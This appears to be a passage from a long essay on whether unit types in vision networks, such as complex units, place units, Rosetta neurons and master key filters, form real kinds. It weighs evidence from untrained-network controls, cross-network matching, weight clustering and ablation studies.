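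Low ratios also arise by chance in the second layer. Suppose a unit there adds up many first-layer activations with random weights, positive and negative, and the first-layer units have random phases. For a given grating, its pre-activation is roughly m + a cos φ, where the random weights determine both the mean m and the swing a. If s stands for the overall strength of the inputs, m follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of s/π, and the root-mean-square size of a is s/2. The unit counts as complex if m is larger than a, because its output then stays above zero throughout the cycle. The probability of this is

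P(m > a) = ½ [1 − 1/√(1 + 8/π²)] ≈ 0.13.

The value of m is equally likely to be below −a, in which case the unit never responds. About 15 per cent (0.13/0.87) of the units that do respond therefore have a ratio below 1. The calculation ignores faster ripples in the response and the search for each unit's best grating, so the figure for a real network could differ. But if 15 per cent of the trained units in such a layer had ratios below 1, an experimenter would have little reason to attribute those ratios to training.

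Trained units can differ from random ones in the size of an effect even when a cut-off does not separate them. In VGG-19, Cadena and colleagues found that every trained unit they examined was more invariant than the random ones.

A class that appears without training may also be an intrinsic kind. Max-pooling units, for example, all tolerate small shifts because of the network's design, whatever the weights before them. Finding a class in an untrained network can therefore rule out training as its cause, but its members may still share another cause.

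### Place cells in networks that recognize objects

Neuroscientists have found several types of spatial cell in the hippocampus of rats and mice and in nearby brain regions. Place cells fire when the animal is in a particular spot, head-direction cells when it faces a particular way, and border cells when it is near a wall. Many researchers believe that these cells together form a map that the animal uses to find its way. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) asked whether units in ordinary vision networks would qualify for the same labels, and they used untrained networks as controls.

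The researchers built a virtual laboratory in which a simulated animal moved around a square area. The animal took 24 views, 15 degrees apart, at each of 289 locations on a 17 × 17 grid, which gave 6,936 pictures. The researchers showed these to two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and to a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They used two versions of each network, one trained to recognize objects in photographs and one with random weights. They then scored the units with measures from earlier work on spatial cells and navigating networks.

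| Label | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Place | The number of fields (patches of activity between 10 pixels and half the area in size) and the highest activation in each |
| Head direction | The length of the average of 24 arrows, one for each direction, each as long as the unit's mean activation in that direction |
| Border | Mean activation near each wall compared with activation in the centre, with a score above 0.5 for the best wall |

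Luo and colleagues found that many units in the trained VGG-16 met the criteria for place, head-direction and border units, in early layers as well as late ones. Most units had mixed selectivity, and a large group was tuned to both place and direction. All three types also appeared in networks with random weights.

Next they tested how much spatial information each layer held. They trained linear decoders, which compute a weighted sum of activations, to estimate the animal's location, direction and distance from the nearest wall. The networks' own weights stayed fixed, so only the decoders learned anything about space. Decoders trained on views from just 30 per cent of the locations did far better on the remaining locations than random guesses or a constant guess at the middle of the range. This was true for all three networks, trained and untrained, although the untrained VGG-16 gave larger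 errors than the trained one.

The researchers then removed units and trained new decoders on the rest. They did this in three ways:

| Units removed | Effect on the new decoders |
|---|---|
| Those with the highest place, direction or border scores | Little change, even after the removal of a large share |
| The same number, chosen at random | Much the same as removing the highest-scoring units |
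| Those with the largest weights in the original decoder | Larger errors, though decoding was still possible after many removals |

Luo and colleagues concluded that spatial cell types may be both inevitable in a complex network and unnecessary for representing space. They wrote that the search for intuitive cell types should be "relegated to history".

The removal results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because redundancy could also produce them. When most units carry some spatial information, the remaining units can make up for those removed. Suppose that each of k units gives an independent, equally noisy estimate of the animal's location. The error of their average is proportional to 1/√k, so removing a tenth of the units raises it by only 5 per cent, and removing half raises it by 41 per cent. This would be true even if every unit were a perfect example of a place cell.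 The experiment does show that a high spatial score is a poor guide to which units a decoder needs, but it cannot show whether place units matter to the network's own task, because that task was to recognize objects.

### The reviewers and the null model

The journal eLife published the preprint with its reviews in August 2024. The editors called the findings important but said the direct evidence for the conclusion was incomplete.

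A reviewer of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* objected that the criteria for classifying units seemed looser than those used for animals. The place units shown as examples were much more weakly tuned than real place cells, and few units were tuned to place but not direction. One head-direction unit responded much more in some parts of the room than in others, so it may have detected something visible from there. Some border units may likewise have detected a wall seen from one angle, whereas many border cells in animals respond whichever way the animal faces.

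The same reviewer cited a test in which an experimenter moves a prominent landmark around the room. The preferred directions of an animal's head-direction cells all rotate together, even those facing away from the landmark. Independent view detectors should fail this test. Another reviewer pointed out that several types of spatial cell keep working in the dark, when a vision network would have no visual information to use. That reviewer also suspected that the patterns on the virtual walls made the task unusually easy.

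The reviewers also criticized the decoders, because locating an animal from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and is not the same as navigating. A better test would be to make a network navigate, silence its spatially tuned units and see whether its navigation fails.

Luo and colleagues replied that they had proposed a null model, not a model of the brain. A null model is a simple system without the supposed purpose, and it shows what an experimenter should expect to find even without that purpose. They argued that anyone who claims a special role for a new cell type must first rule out such an explanation. They planned to blur the images to match rodents' eyesight and to try other rooms, but eLife still lists the preprint as not revised.

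The reply is a good one when the only evidence for a class is that some cells pass a test. If units with random weights also pass, passing is not evidence of learning or purpose. But a null model only provides a baseline for real data to exceed, and the researchers did not measure whether cells in animals exceed it. One result their networks have not reproduced is the way the preferred directions of head-direction cells rotate together.

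One reviewer also argued that "place cell" was never meant as a theory. The cells are named for where they fire, and researchers who use the name still disagree about their function. This defense treats place cells as a class defined by activity. Showing that they are more than that requires evidence beyond the responses used to define them, and development may provide some. *Developmental perspectives on spatial navigation* (Chen, Tan and Wang, 2025), a review of work on young rodents, reports that head-direction cells appear first, followed by border cells, place cells and finally grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. None of the four types is defined by age, so the order is new information about them. But it partly reflects the order in which the senses and the ability to move mature, so it need not mean that each type has its own circuit.

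### Place fields from random input

An untrained network can contain place units because neighbouring locations have similar views, and a network with random weights usually gives similar outputs for similar images. A unit's pre-activation therefore rises and falls smoothly as the simulated animal moves. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves separate regions where the unit is active. If only one or two of these regions remain, they look like place fields.

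The same idea may explain much about real place cells. A place cell usually has a single field in a small box but several, of different shapes and sizes, in a large room. Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak (2025), in *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities*, reproduced the arrangement of the fields by generating a smooth random surface and keeping only the parts above a threshold. For example, if a high threshold leaves an average of 0.2 fields per square metre, scattered at random, then in a box of one square metre 82 per cent of cells have no field, 16 per cent have one and fewer than 2 per cent have more. In a room of ten square metres, the average is two fields and 59 per cent of cells have more than one. Cells that looked like precise markers of single places in the box would therefore look much less orderly in the room.

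Panikkassery and Treves (2025), in *Place cells full of sound and fury, signifying nothing*, welcomed the result as a way to escape "prejudiced functionalist assumptions" about these cells. A preprint, *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks*, likewise argues that input connections that learn about place cannot easily explain much of what place cells do. It is therefore risky to infer a purpose from the shape of a field. An animal may still use the fields, since later cells could learn to use a random code as long as it stayed the same.

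### Faces and numbers

Researchers have also reported units in untrained vision networks that prefer faces to other objects, or pictures with a particular number of dots. If these reports are right, such preferences in a trained network don't prove that it learned about faces or numbers. But labels such as "face unit" or "number unit" may be too strong for units in untrained networks as well.

Some of these units could be products of the search. If an experimenter tests 40,000 units and accepts any preference that chance would produce once in a thousand cases, about 40 units will pass even if none has a real preference. Testing the chosen units on new pictures removes most of these, but not units that respond to something simpler that pictures of faces have in common, such as a pale oval with dark patches in its upper half. A random filter that happens to match that layout will keep responding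 more strongly to faces in every new set of similar photographs.

A preference for a number can also come from very simple parts. Suppose that one input to a unit grows in step with the number of dots, n, while another starts to grow only above four dots and has a weight of −2. The unit's pre-activation is

n − 2 ReLU(n − 4),

which is 1 for one dot, 4 for four dots, 2 for six and 0 for eight. The unit is tuned to four, and among thousands of random combinations of weights a few will resemble this one. However, its inputs may respond to the amount of ink on the page and not to the number of dots. Keeping the total area of the dots constant does not fully solve the problem, because the total length of their outlines then grows with √n. Sixteen dots have four times as much outline as one dot of the same total area, so a unit that responds to edges could still tell them apart. To defend the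 label, an experimenter would have to vary area, outline and spacing separately and show that the preferred number stays the same.

### Matching units between networks

Olah and colleagues claimed that similar features form in different networks, and reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several. They recognized these detectors by eye. To compare whole networks, researchers need a rule for deciding when two units correspond. The rule can't use a unit's position in its layer, because training can put the same detector in channel 12 of one network and channel 200 of another.

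The usual approach is to show both networks the same images and correlate the activations. For unit u in one network and unit v in the other,

r(u, v) = (1/N) Σ (uᵢ − μ_u)(vᵢ − μ_v)/(σ_u σ_v),

where the sum runs over N images or image positions, μ is a unit's average activation and σ is its standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, introduced three ways to match units between networks. One pairs each unit with a single unit in the other network, another predicts each unit from a few units in the other network, and the third matches groups with groups. The choice affects how similar two networks appear. Suppose one network has a unit for dog heads facing either way, another has separate units for left-facing and right-facing heads, and the first unit's activation is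 the sum of the other two. If those two vary independently and by equal amounts, each has a correlation of only 0.71 with the first unit. One-to-one matching then makes the networks look different, even though the two units together predict the first perfectly.

According to a summary in *Agent Embeddings* (2018), Li and colleagues found that networks reliably learn early units resembling Gabor filters, but units for more meaningful things sometimes differ between networks. This work therefore supports the early families in the Circuits catalogue better than the later ones.

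### Rosetta neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Amil Dravid and colleagues, extended the search to networks trained for different tasks. Five of the eight networks take in images: two ResNet-50s and a vision transformer trained with or without labels, another transformer that learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and a version of CLIP. The other three generate images. The researchers recorded a generator's activations while it made pictures, then ran the pictures through the other networks. They compared activations after the nonlinearity because these gave more distinctive maps than other values.

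The researchers kept a pair of units from two networks only if each unit was among the five in its own network that correlated best with the other. They then grouped pairs whose units in the generator behaved alike. They typically found about 50 shared concepts using 1,600 generated pictures. Some were object parts, such as heads and hands, and others were simpler, such as outlines, shading or the colour red. The search used no labels, so the shared units could not come from a list of words, as they can in Network Dissection. But people still had to look at the results to say what the units had in common.

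The rule for keeping pairs needs a control, because it has no minimum correlation. Take the strictest version, in which each unit must be the other's single best match, and suppose that each network has N units. If the correlations were independent random numbers, any given pair would have a probability of 1/(2N − 1) of having the highest value in both its row and its column of the table. There are N² pairs, so the expected number of matches is

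N²/(2N − 1),

or about half of N. Real correlations are not independent, but the calculation shows that a long list of matches need not mean much.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) supplied such a control in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They applied the strict version of the rule to much larger transformers from three families, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. For each comparison, they paired one of these networks with an image generator of similar size and showed the network 50,000 generated pictures spread evenly over ImageNet's classes. When they repeated the procedure with untrained networks, using three random seeds, they found only a marginal number of matches, and larger networks did not have systematically more. The matches between trained networks therefore come from something the networks learned.

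The number of matches between trained networks grew steadily with size. If x is the average number of units in the two networks, the count closely followed

matches = c xᵅ,

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. From the smallest networks to the largest, the number of units rises about fifteenfold, from 40,000 to 600,000. The formula then gives between four and seven times as many matches, so the share of units with a match falls to somewhere between a quarter and less than half of its original value. Larger networks have more units in common, but a growing majority of their units have no counterpart under this rule.

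Dravid and colleagues also found that the matched units became more selective as networks grew, while the others remained less selective. They explain both trends by superposition. In their account, a network represents the most useful features in units of their own and stores the rest as mixtures. The most useful features are likely to be the same in two networks, but the others can be mixed in many ways, so the mixtures differ between networks. The first and third views would then each be right about a different part of the same layer, with names for single units suiting the matched minority and feature directions suiting the rest. The explanation assumes that the usefulness of features falls off in a particular way, so the observed growth supports it without excluding other accounts.

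### Agreement without matching units

If most units have no counterpart in other networks, recurrence may be easier to find in directions. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 networks. Because single units have no natural correspondence between networks, the researchers described each network's activity with 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other networks. Many of the networks shared a set of dimensions that people could interpret. These dimensions also predicted people's judgements of how similar objects are, and the activity of cells in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, well.

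The macaque result is useful because a monkey's brain is built differently from these networks and did not learn from their training photographs. This makes it less likely that the similar dimensions in the two come from a quirk of one popular data set. Thasarathan and colleagues provide related evidence with the features they found in three networks using a shared sparse autoencoder. Both results are stronger evidence for shared properties of images than for shared types of unit.

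### Whether a shared cause counts against a kind

Networks can share classes of units because they were trained on the same images or because they have similar designs. Six of the eight networks in *Rosetta Neurons* were trained on ImageNet, so the concepts they share could partly come from that dataset, though the paper suggests that they are inherent in the visual world. All the networks that Dravid and colleagues compared in 2026 were built on transformers, so their similarities could come from that design. To separate these causes, an experimenter could train several designs on several unrelated image collections and see whether the appearance of a class depends on the design, the collection or neither.

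A class of units can be an intrinsic kind even if it recurs because of a shared cause in the data or the design. Boyd's standard requires a shared cause, such as the common ancestry of tigers. If curve detectors recur because photographs contain curves, that is a reason to expect them in the next network trained on photographs, though a network trained only on pictures of straight lines might have none.

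A correlation can also match units that respond to different things if those things appear together in the test pictures. One set of matches in *Rosetta Neurons* comes from generated pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, and the shared concepts include a hand and skin tone as well as the fish. In such pictures, a unit for hands and a unit for skin would rise and fall together, so a correlation could pair them even though they would respond very differently to a photograph of a face. Researchers can guard against this by finding matches with one set of images and checking them with a very different set, such as drawings.

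A kind also doesn't have to appear in every network. Cadena and colleagues reported almost no phase-invariant units in ResNet-50's early layers, so phase invariance is probably not something every vision network must have. But this doesn't affect whether the invariant units in VGG-19 share a cause, just as the fact that fish lack wings doesn't affect whether birds are a real group.

Recurrence also doesn't show whether units fall into separate groups. If two networks each had detectors for every degree of curvature from a straight line to a curve, each detector in one could closely match one in the other, even with no gap between line detectors and curve detectors. And because all these methods compare activations, two matched units may compute the same response in different ways.

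## Whether the classes match the weights and matter to the network's output

Because units with the same responses can work in different ways, a stricter test starts with the weights. If a class is an intrinsic kind, sorting units by their weights or connections, without showing the network any images, should produce much the same class. Its members should also serve the same function, so silencing them should make the network lose the same ability each time. A cut-off on a response score could not produce either result.

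### Sorting filters by their shape

Weights are hard to sort in an ordinary convolutional layer because each output channel applies a different filter to every input channel. If Xⱼ is the map of input channel j, Kᵢⱼ is a filter and ∗ means sliding the filter over the map, output channel i computes

Yᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ ∗ Xⱼ

before its bias and nonlinearity. A layer with 100 input and 100 output channels therefore has 10,000 filters. Many newer networks split this work into two steps, an arrangement called depthwise-separable convolution. The depthwise step applies one filter to each input channel, and the pointwise step mixes the results at each position:

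Yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (Kⱼ ∗ Xⱼ).

The layer now has only 100 filters, which contain all its spatial patterns, and 10,000 single numbers wᵢⱼ.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million trained depthwise filters of 5 × 5 weights and more than a million of 7 × 7. They subtracted each filter's mean and scaled the filter to length 1, so that only its shape mattered. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each filter into one number between 0 and 1 and rebuild the filter from that number. By varying the number from 0 to 1, they produced a spectrum of shapes, which they divided by hand into ten patterns. The most common is a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a broader one, which has a positive centre and a negative surround. Others include its negative, its first and second derivatives, and crosses.

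To classify a 7 × 7 filter, the researchers compared it with 10,000 shapes along the spectrum and accepted the closest one if its cosine dissimilarity to the filter was below 0.3. For 5 × 5 filters, the limit was 0.2.

| Network | Share of filters classified |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 95.2% |
| HorNet Tiny | 80.7% |
| EfficientNet-B4 (5 × 5 filters) | 73.8% |
| ConvMixer | 56.6% |
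| MogaNet XLarge | 55.3% |

The cut-off is fairly loose. If dissimilarity is one minus the cosine, a filter passes when its correlation with the closest shape is above 0.7, so the shape may account for only about 49 per cent of the variation in the filter's weights. Pure noise would still rarely match this well, because a 7 × 7 filter with its mean removed has 48 free numbers, and a noise filter's correlation with any given shape is typically about 0.14. But neighbouring weights in a trained filter may be similar, so smooth random filters, which would match more often than noise does, would be a better control.

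A high share shows that the filters lie near a single curve through the space of possible filters, but people chose where to cut that curve, so it doesn't show that the filters form separate groups. Better evidence for groups is the distinct clusters that Babaiee and colleagues saw in a plot of the ConvNeXt filters on their three main axes of variation.

Training seems to produce the patterns. They emerged gradually in a ConvMixer that the researchers followed for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). They were missing when the same design trained on only ten ImageNet classes or on CIFAR-10, a small set of images. However, when the researchers started a ConvMixer with filters already in these shapes, the filters changed little, and 96 per cent fitted the patterns after training. The shapes a network ends with can therefore depend on its starting weights as well as its training images.

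### Eight filters instead of thousands

Babaiee's team later asked how few shapes a network needs. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, took 50 shapes from an autoencoder's spectrum and replaced every filter f in a trained ConvNeXtV2 Tiny with the closest version of one of them,

f ≈ a s + b,

where s is the shape and the numbers a and b are chosen separately for each filter. They removed shapes one at a time, always dropping the one whose loss hurt accuracy least, and repeated the search among close variants of the ten best. Accuracy fell sharply once fewer than about eight were left. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet, with no further training after the replacement.

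| Network | Original filters | Original accuracy | Eight chosen shapes | Ten evenly spaced shapes | Eight random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 2.0% | 0.09% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 0.96% |

Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The eight shapes came from a search on one network and worked in another with a different design, so they capture something the two networks share. This result concerns both the filters' weights and their role in the network's output, because the search kept the shapes that preserved the network's accuracy. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports that smooth versions of the shapes, built from Gaussians and their derivatives, work almost as well as the learned filters.

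The count of eight depends on how we decide that two filters are alike. The number a can be negative, which turns a positive centre into a negative one. The 2024 study counted those as two patterns, but here a single shape covers both. Babaiee and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the pointwise weights after the filter can absorb a. Their justification is based on how the network computes, which is the kind of reason Boyd's standard requires for deciding whether two arrangements are the same.

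The team also trained networks from the start with the eight filters fixed. ConvNeXtV2 Tiny reached 82.7 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent when it learned its own filters without extra pretraining. Eight shapes are enough, but this doesn't prove that an ordinary network relies on only eight, because the pointwise weights can adapt to the fixed filters.

### Whether the shapes match any named class

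A few of the shapes resemble familiar detectors. The first derivative of a Gaussian is positive on one side and negative on the other, so it responds to edges of one orientation when applied directly to an image. Its output varies with phase, as a simple unit's does. The difference of Gaussians is round, so it has no preferred orientation. It resembles models of retinal cells, which come before Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells in the visual pathway.

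None of the filter shapes could identify a complex unit, because phase invariance requires combining several filters through a nonlinearity. In a later layer, a filter acts on the map of an earlier channel, so its output depends on what that channel detects. The same filter with a positive centre could pick out isolated wheels in one channel and isolated eyes in another. Sorting those two units by filter shape would put them in the same class, although sorting them by their responses would separate them.

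Transfer experiments support the idea that a depthwise filter's shape does not determine its function. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt Tiny on ImageNet's man-made objects, copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining weights on natural objects. The new network reached 86.9 per cent accuracy, the same as a network that learned its own filters. When they shuffled the copied filters randomly across layers before training the remaining weights, accuracy was still 86.2 per cent.

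Filters also transferred between designs. A ConvNeXt Femto recognized breeds of pets with 55.5 per cent accuracy using frozen filters from a HorNet trained on photographs of food, compared with 52.4 per cent using frozen filters from a ConvNeXt Femto trained on the pets. Pointwise weights transferred badly. Freezing them reduced accuracy on the food photographs from 87.6 to 63.6 per cent, even when they came from a network trained on the same photographs. The researchers suggest that this drop may reflect the difficulty of training new weights around old ones that had adapted to other weights, so it doesn't prove that pointwise weights are specialized.

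The clusters are thus good candidates for kinds of filter, but a filter is only one part of a unit's weights, and filters of the same kind can do different jobs in different units. What a unit detects depends much more on the pointwise weights, which these studies did not classify.

Babaiee and colleagues saw no pattern in random samples of filters from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which use ordinary convolutions. Olah and colleagues did find curves in the weights of InceptionV1, but they knew from the units' responses which pairs of curve detectors to examine. They used the weights to confirm a class they had already identified, which is a weaker result than finding the class in the weights alone.

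### One unit with two sets of inputs

Sorting by connections can also split a single unit. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, started from the idea that a polysemantic unit is a point where several circuits meet. For each of the 100 images that activate a unit k most, they calculated how much each unit i in the layer below contributes:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ,

where A is an activation and the second factor is the rate at which the upper unit's activation changes with the lower unit's. If the upper unit applies a ReLU to a weighted sum, this factor is simply the weight wᵢ while the unit is active, so Rᵢ = wᵢAᵢ. The researchers then used k-means to divide the 100 lists of contributions into two clusters and treated each cluster as a "virtual" unit.

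Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 from a fur detector, 1 from a maze detector and 0 from an aeroplane detector. A picture of a dog gives contributions of (1, 0, 0), and a picture of a maze gives (0, 1, 0). Adding an aeroplane to either picture doesn't change these contributions, because the aeroplane detector's weight is 0. But it would affect a method that clustered the pictures by all the activations in a layer. Dreyer and colleagues found that clusters based on contributions matched CLIP's similarity scores for the images better than clusters based on activations did.

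They examined the second-to-last layers of three ResNets. In ResNet-50, one unit's top images split into printed letters and orcas, and another's into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. K-means set to two clusters will split any set of images, so these examples have to be compared with the rest of the layer. The top images of a few hundred of the 2,048 units separated much more clearly than those of the others, which suggests that most units in this layer have one main theme, at least among their top images.

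Grouping a unit's top images by appearance, with CLIP, sometimes gave different results from grouping them by the contributions from the layer below, as PURE does. CLIP separated one unit's images into dogs and toy windmills. The contributions did not support that split, and the unit seemed to respond to triangles, which occur in both dogs' ears and windmills' sails. A researcher who looked only at the objects in the images would have called the unit polysemantic. For other units, the contributions split the images by object class when CLIP did not, so PURE is not fully reliable either.

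The method uses activations as well as weights. A unit has the same weights for every image, so in the simple case above, the contributions differ only because the lower activations do, and the weights determine which of those differences matter. The split also exists only in the unit's inputs. The unit passes one number to later layers, whether letters or an orca produced it, so those layers need other units to distinguish the two cases. "Orca unit" and "letter unit" may therefore name two circuits that lead to one unit, but not two roles that the unit plays on its own.

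### Silencing one unit at a time

Researchers usually find out what a unit does for a network by ablation, which means silencing the unit and measuring what the network can no longer do. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues used ablation in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) to test whether units with high class selectivity matter more than others. They studied a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set the activation of single units to zero, or of whole channels in the convolutional networks, and recorded how much the network's error on new images increased.

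Silencing the more selective units did not generally do more damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues found no sign that selective channels mattered more in the ImageNet network. They concluded that class selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance and might even harm a network. They also warned that methods based on highly selective units, or on the image that activates a unit most, could mislead researchers.

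The warning is broader than the data support, because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, such as "truck", and acknowledged that their results might not hold for features. A curve detector has low class selectivity because clocks, cups and wheels all contain curves. If a network depended heavily on its curve detectors, they would count as important but unselective units in this experiment.

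A unit's measured importance also depends on how the experimenter silences it. In the CIFAR-10 networks, fixing channels at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero, probably because a channel that is usually silent then sends later layers a signal for every image.

### Damage to single classes

Average accuracy can conceal large losses. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, silenced units in AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene. They recorded the loss of accuracy for every class separately. When all K classes have the same number of test images, the overall loss is the average of the losses dₖ for the separate classes:

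overall loss = (1/K) Σ dₖ.

One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Silencing it reduced overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over the 365 classes, those two losses lower overall accuracy by only 0.06 and 0.04 points. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points, which alone lowers overall accuracy by 0.14 points.

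For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Class selectivity again predicted the overall loss poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the largest loss in any class well. The two studies therefore agree on what they both measured. Removing a selective unit has little effect on a network's average accuracy because it affects few classes.

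Choosing the worst class for each unit exaggerates the damage somewhat. Suppose silencing a unit had no systematic effect but randomly turned 2 per cent of answers from right to wrong and another 2 per cent from wrong to right. With Places' 200 test images per class, the worst of 365 classes would typically lose four or five points. With ImageNet's 50 images per class, the worst of 1,000 would lose about ten. A loss of 50 points is far larger than either. The damaged classes also made sense, since the waterfall unit mattered to fountains and hot springs too. Smaller losses need a check, such as choosing the worst class with half of the images and measuring its loss with the other half.

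Zhou and colleagues also silenced several units together. For each class, they repeatedly removed the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units this way lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing units at random had almost no effect.

These results give some support to labels for individual units, but less to "object detector" as a class of units. The bed unit matters to recognizing bedrooms, even if it would fail the strict tests that Gale and colleagues applied to supposed object detectors. However, one unit helps with bedrooms and another with waterfalls, and the experiments do not show that the two share anything beyond being useful for a few scene classes.

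The size of a unit's weights also predicts its importance. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights was related to both the overall loss and the largest class loss. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicates its importance, and that some units matter to most classes, some to a few and some to none. But a unit with large weights could detect anything, so weight size ranks units by importance without sorting them into types.

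### Training a network without selective units

Ablation shows whether a finished network uses its selective units, but a network might have managed equally well without developing any. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training. In outline, the network minimizes

total loss = classification loss + β × average class selectivity.

A positive β discourages selective units, a negative β encourages them, and β = 0 gives ordinary training. The experimenter can then compare the accuracy of networks whose units differ in selectivity.

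*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes the result as showing that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. This is stronger evidence against the need for class-selective units than single-unit ablation provides. The bed unit can still be important in its own network, because a network trained under a different penalty can find a different solution, while one that has learned to use a unit can depend on it.

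*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important during the first epochs of training. It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, in which more selective networks were better at withstanding images altered to fool them but worse at coping with natural disturbances. Whether selectivity is useful therefore depends on the stage of training and the kind of disturbance the network has to handle.

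Findings about class selectivity also may not hold for other kinds of selectivity. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita found in 2018 that silencing units with sharp orientation tuning reduced accuracy more than silencing units with weak tuning. The oldest labels, simple and complex, are both defined partly by orientation tuning, so this result is more relevant to them than the findings about class selectivity are. For the same reason, it doesn't distinguish simple units from complex ones.

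### Why finding no damage proves little

If silencing a unit changes nothing, the unit may be useless or another unit may be doing the same job. Suppose two units both output 1 when a wheel is present and 0 otherwise, and a later unit computes

ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 0.5).

With both units working, the later unit outputs 1.5 for a wheel. Silencing either one reduces this to 0.5, which may be enough for the network to recognize a bicycle, and silencing both reduces it to 0. An experimenter who silenced the units one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the network needs at least one of them.

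Morcos and colleagues point out that dropout, a training method that randomly silences units, encourages a network to store the same information in several places. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes a 2018 replication in which silencing units one at a time gave results that agreed with theirs, but silencing many together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

Testing every combination is impractical, because a layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs and far more groups of larger sizes. A proposed class narrows the search by specifying which units to silence together. If the ten curve detectors can compensate for one another's loss, silencing all ten should do much more damage than the sum of the damage from silencing each alone. The experimenter should compare this with the damage from silencing other groups of ten in the same layer with similar activations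 and total weights, since silencing any ten strong units might disrupt later layers.

### Removing a unit from a decoder is a different experiment

Luo, Mok and Love removed spatially tuned units only from the input to a separate decoder, and trained a new decoder on the remaining units. By contrast, when units are ablated inside the network, the later weights are not adjusted to compensate.

The two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose units A and B both carry signal s, only unit C carries signal t, and the network's output is 3A.

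| Unit removed | New decoder trained on the other units | Network with that unit silenced |
|---|---|---|
| A | Still recovers s, from B | Output is always zero |
| C | Cannot recover t | Output does not change |

Removing each unit from the decoder in turn would suggest that A is unimportant and C is important, although the network's output depends only on A. The decoder test shows whether the other units in a layer also contain a given piece of information, while ablation shows whether the trained network relies on a particular unit.

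### What result would support a kind

A convincing case would meet both halves of the test in the same units. For complex units, an experimenter could pick out, using only the second layer's weights, every unit that takes positive input from opposite pairs of filters at one orientation. If "complex" is an intrinsic kind, most of these units should respond about equally to gratings at every phase, and few of the other units should.

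The experimenter would next silence the whole group to test a prediction about its function. Later units should become more sensitive to the phase of a pattern and to which side of an edge is dark, and the network should make more mistakes on photographs where those details vary. Silencing matched groups of other units should produce smaller effects of this kind, even if it reduces overall accuracy just as much. The same grouping rule should also work in a second network that the experimenter had not examined when choosing the rule.

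If the complex units shared their wiring but silencing them had no distinctive effect, even when possible backup units were silenced too, "complex" would name a kind of circuit with no common function. If units with many different wirings all helped the network ignore phase, they might still form a kind defined by that role, but only if the role also predicted how they behave in tests that do not involve phase. If grouping units by their weights placed half of the phase-invariant units with the simple ones, the label would describe little more than how the units respond.
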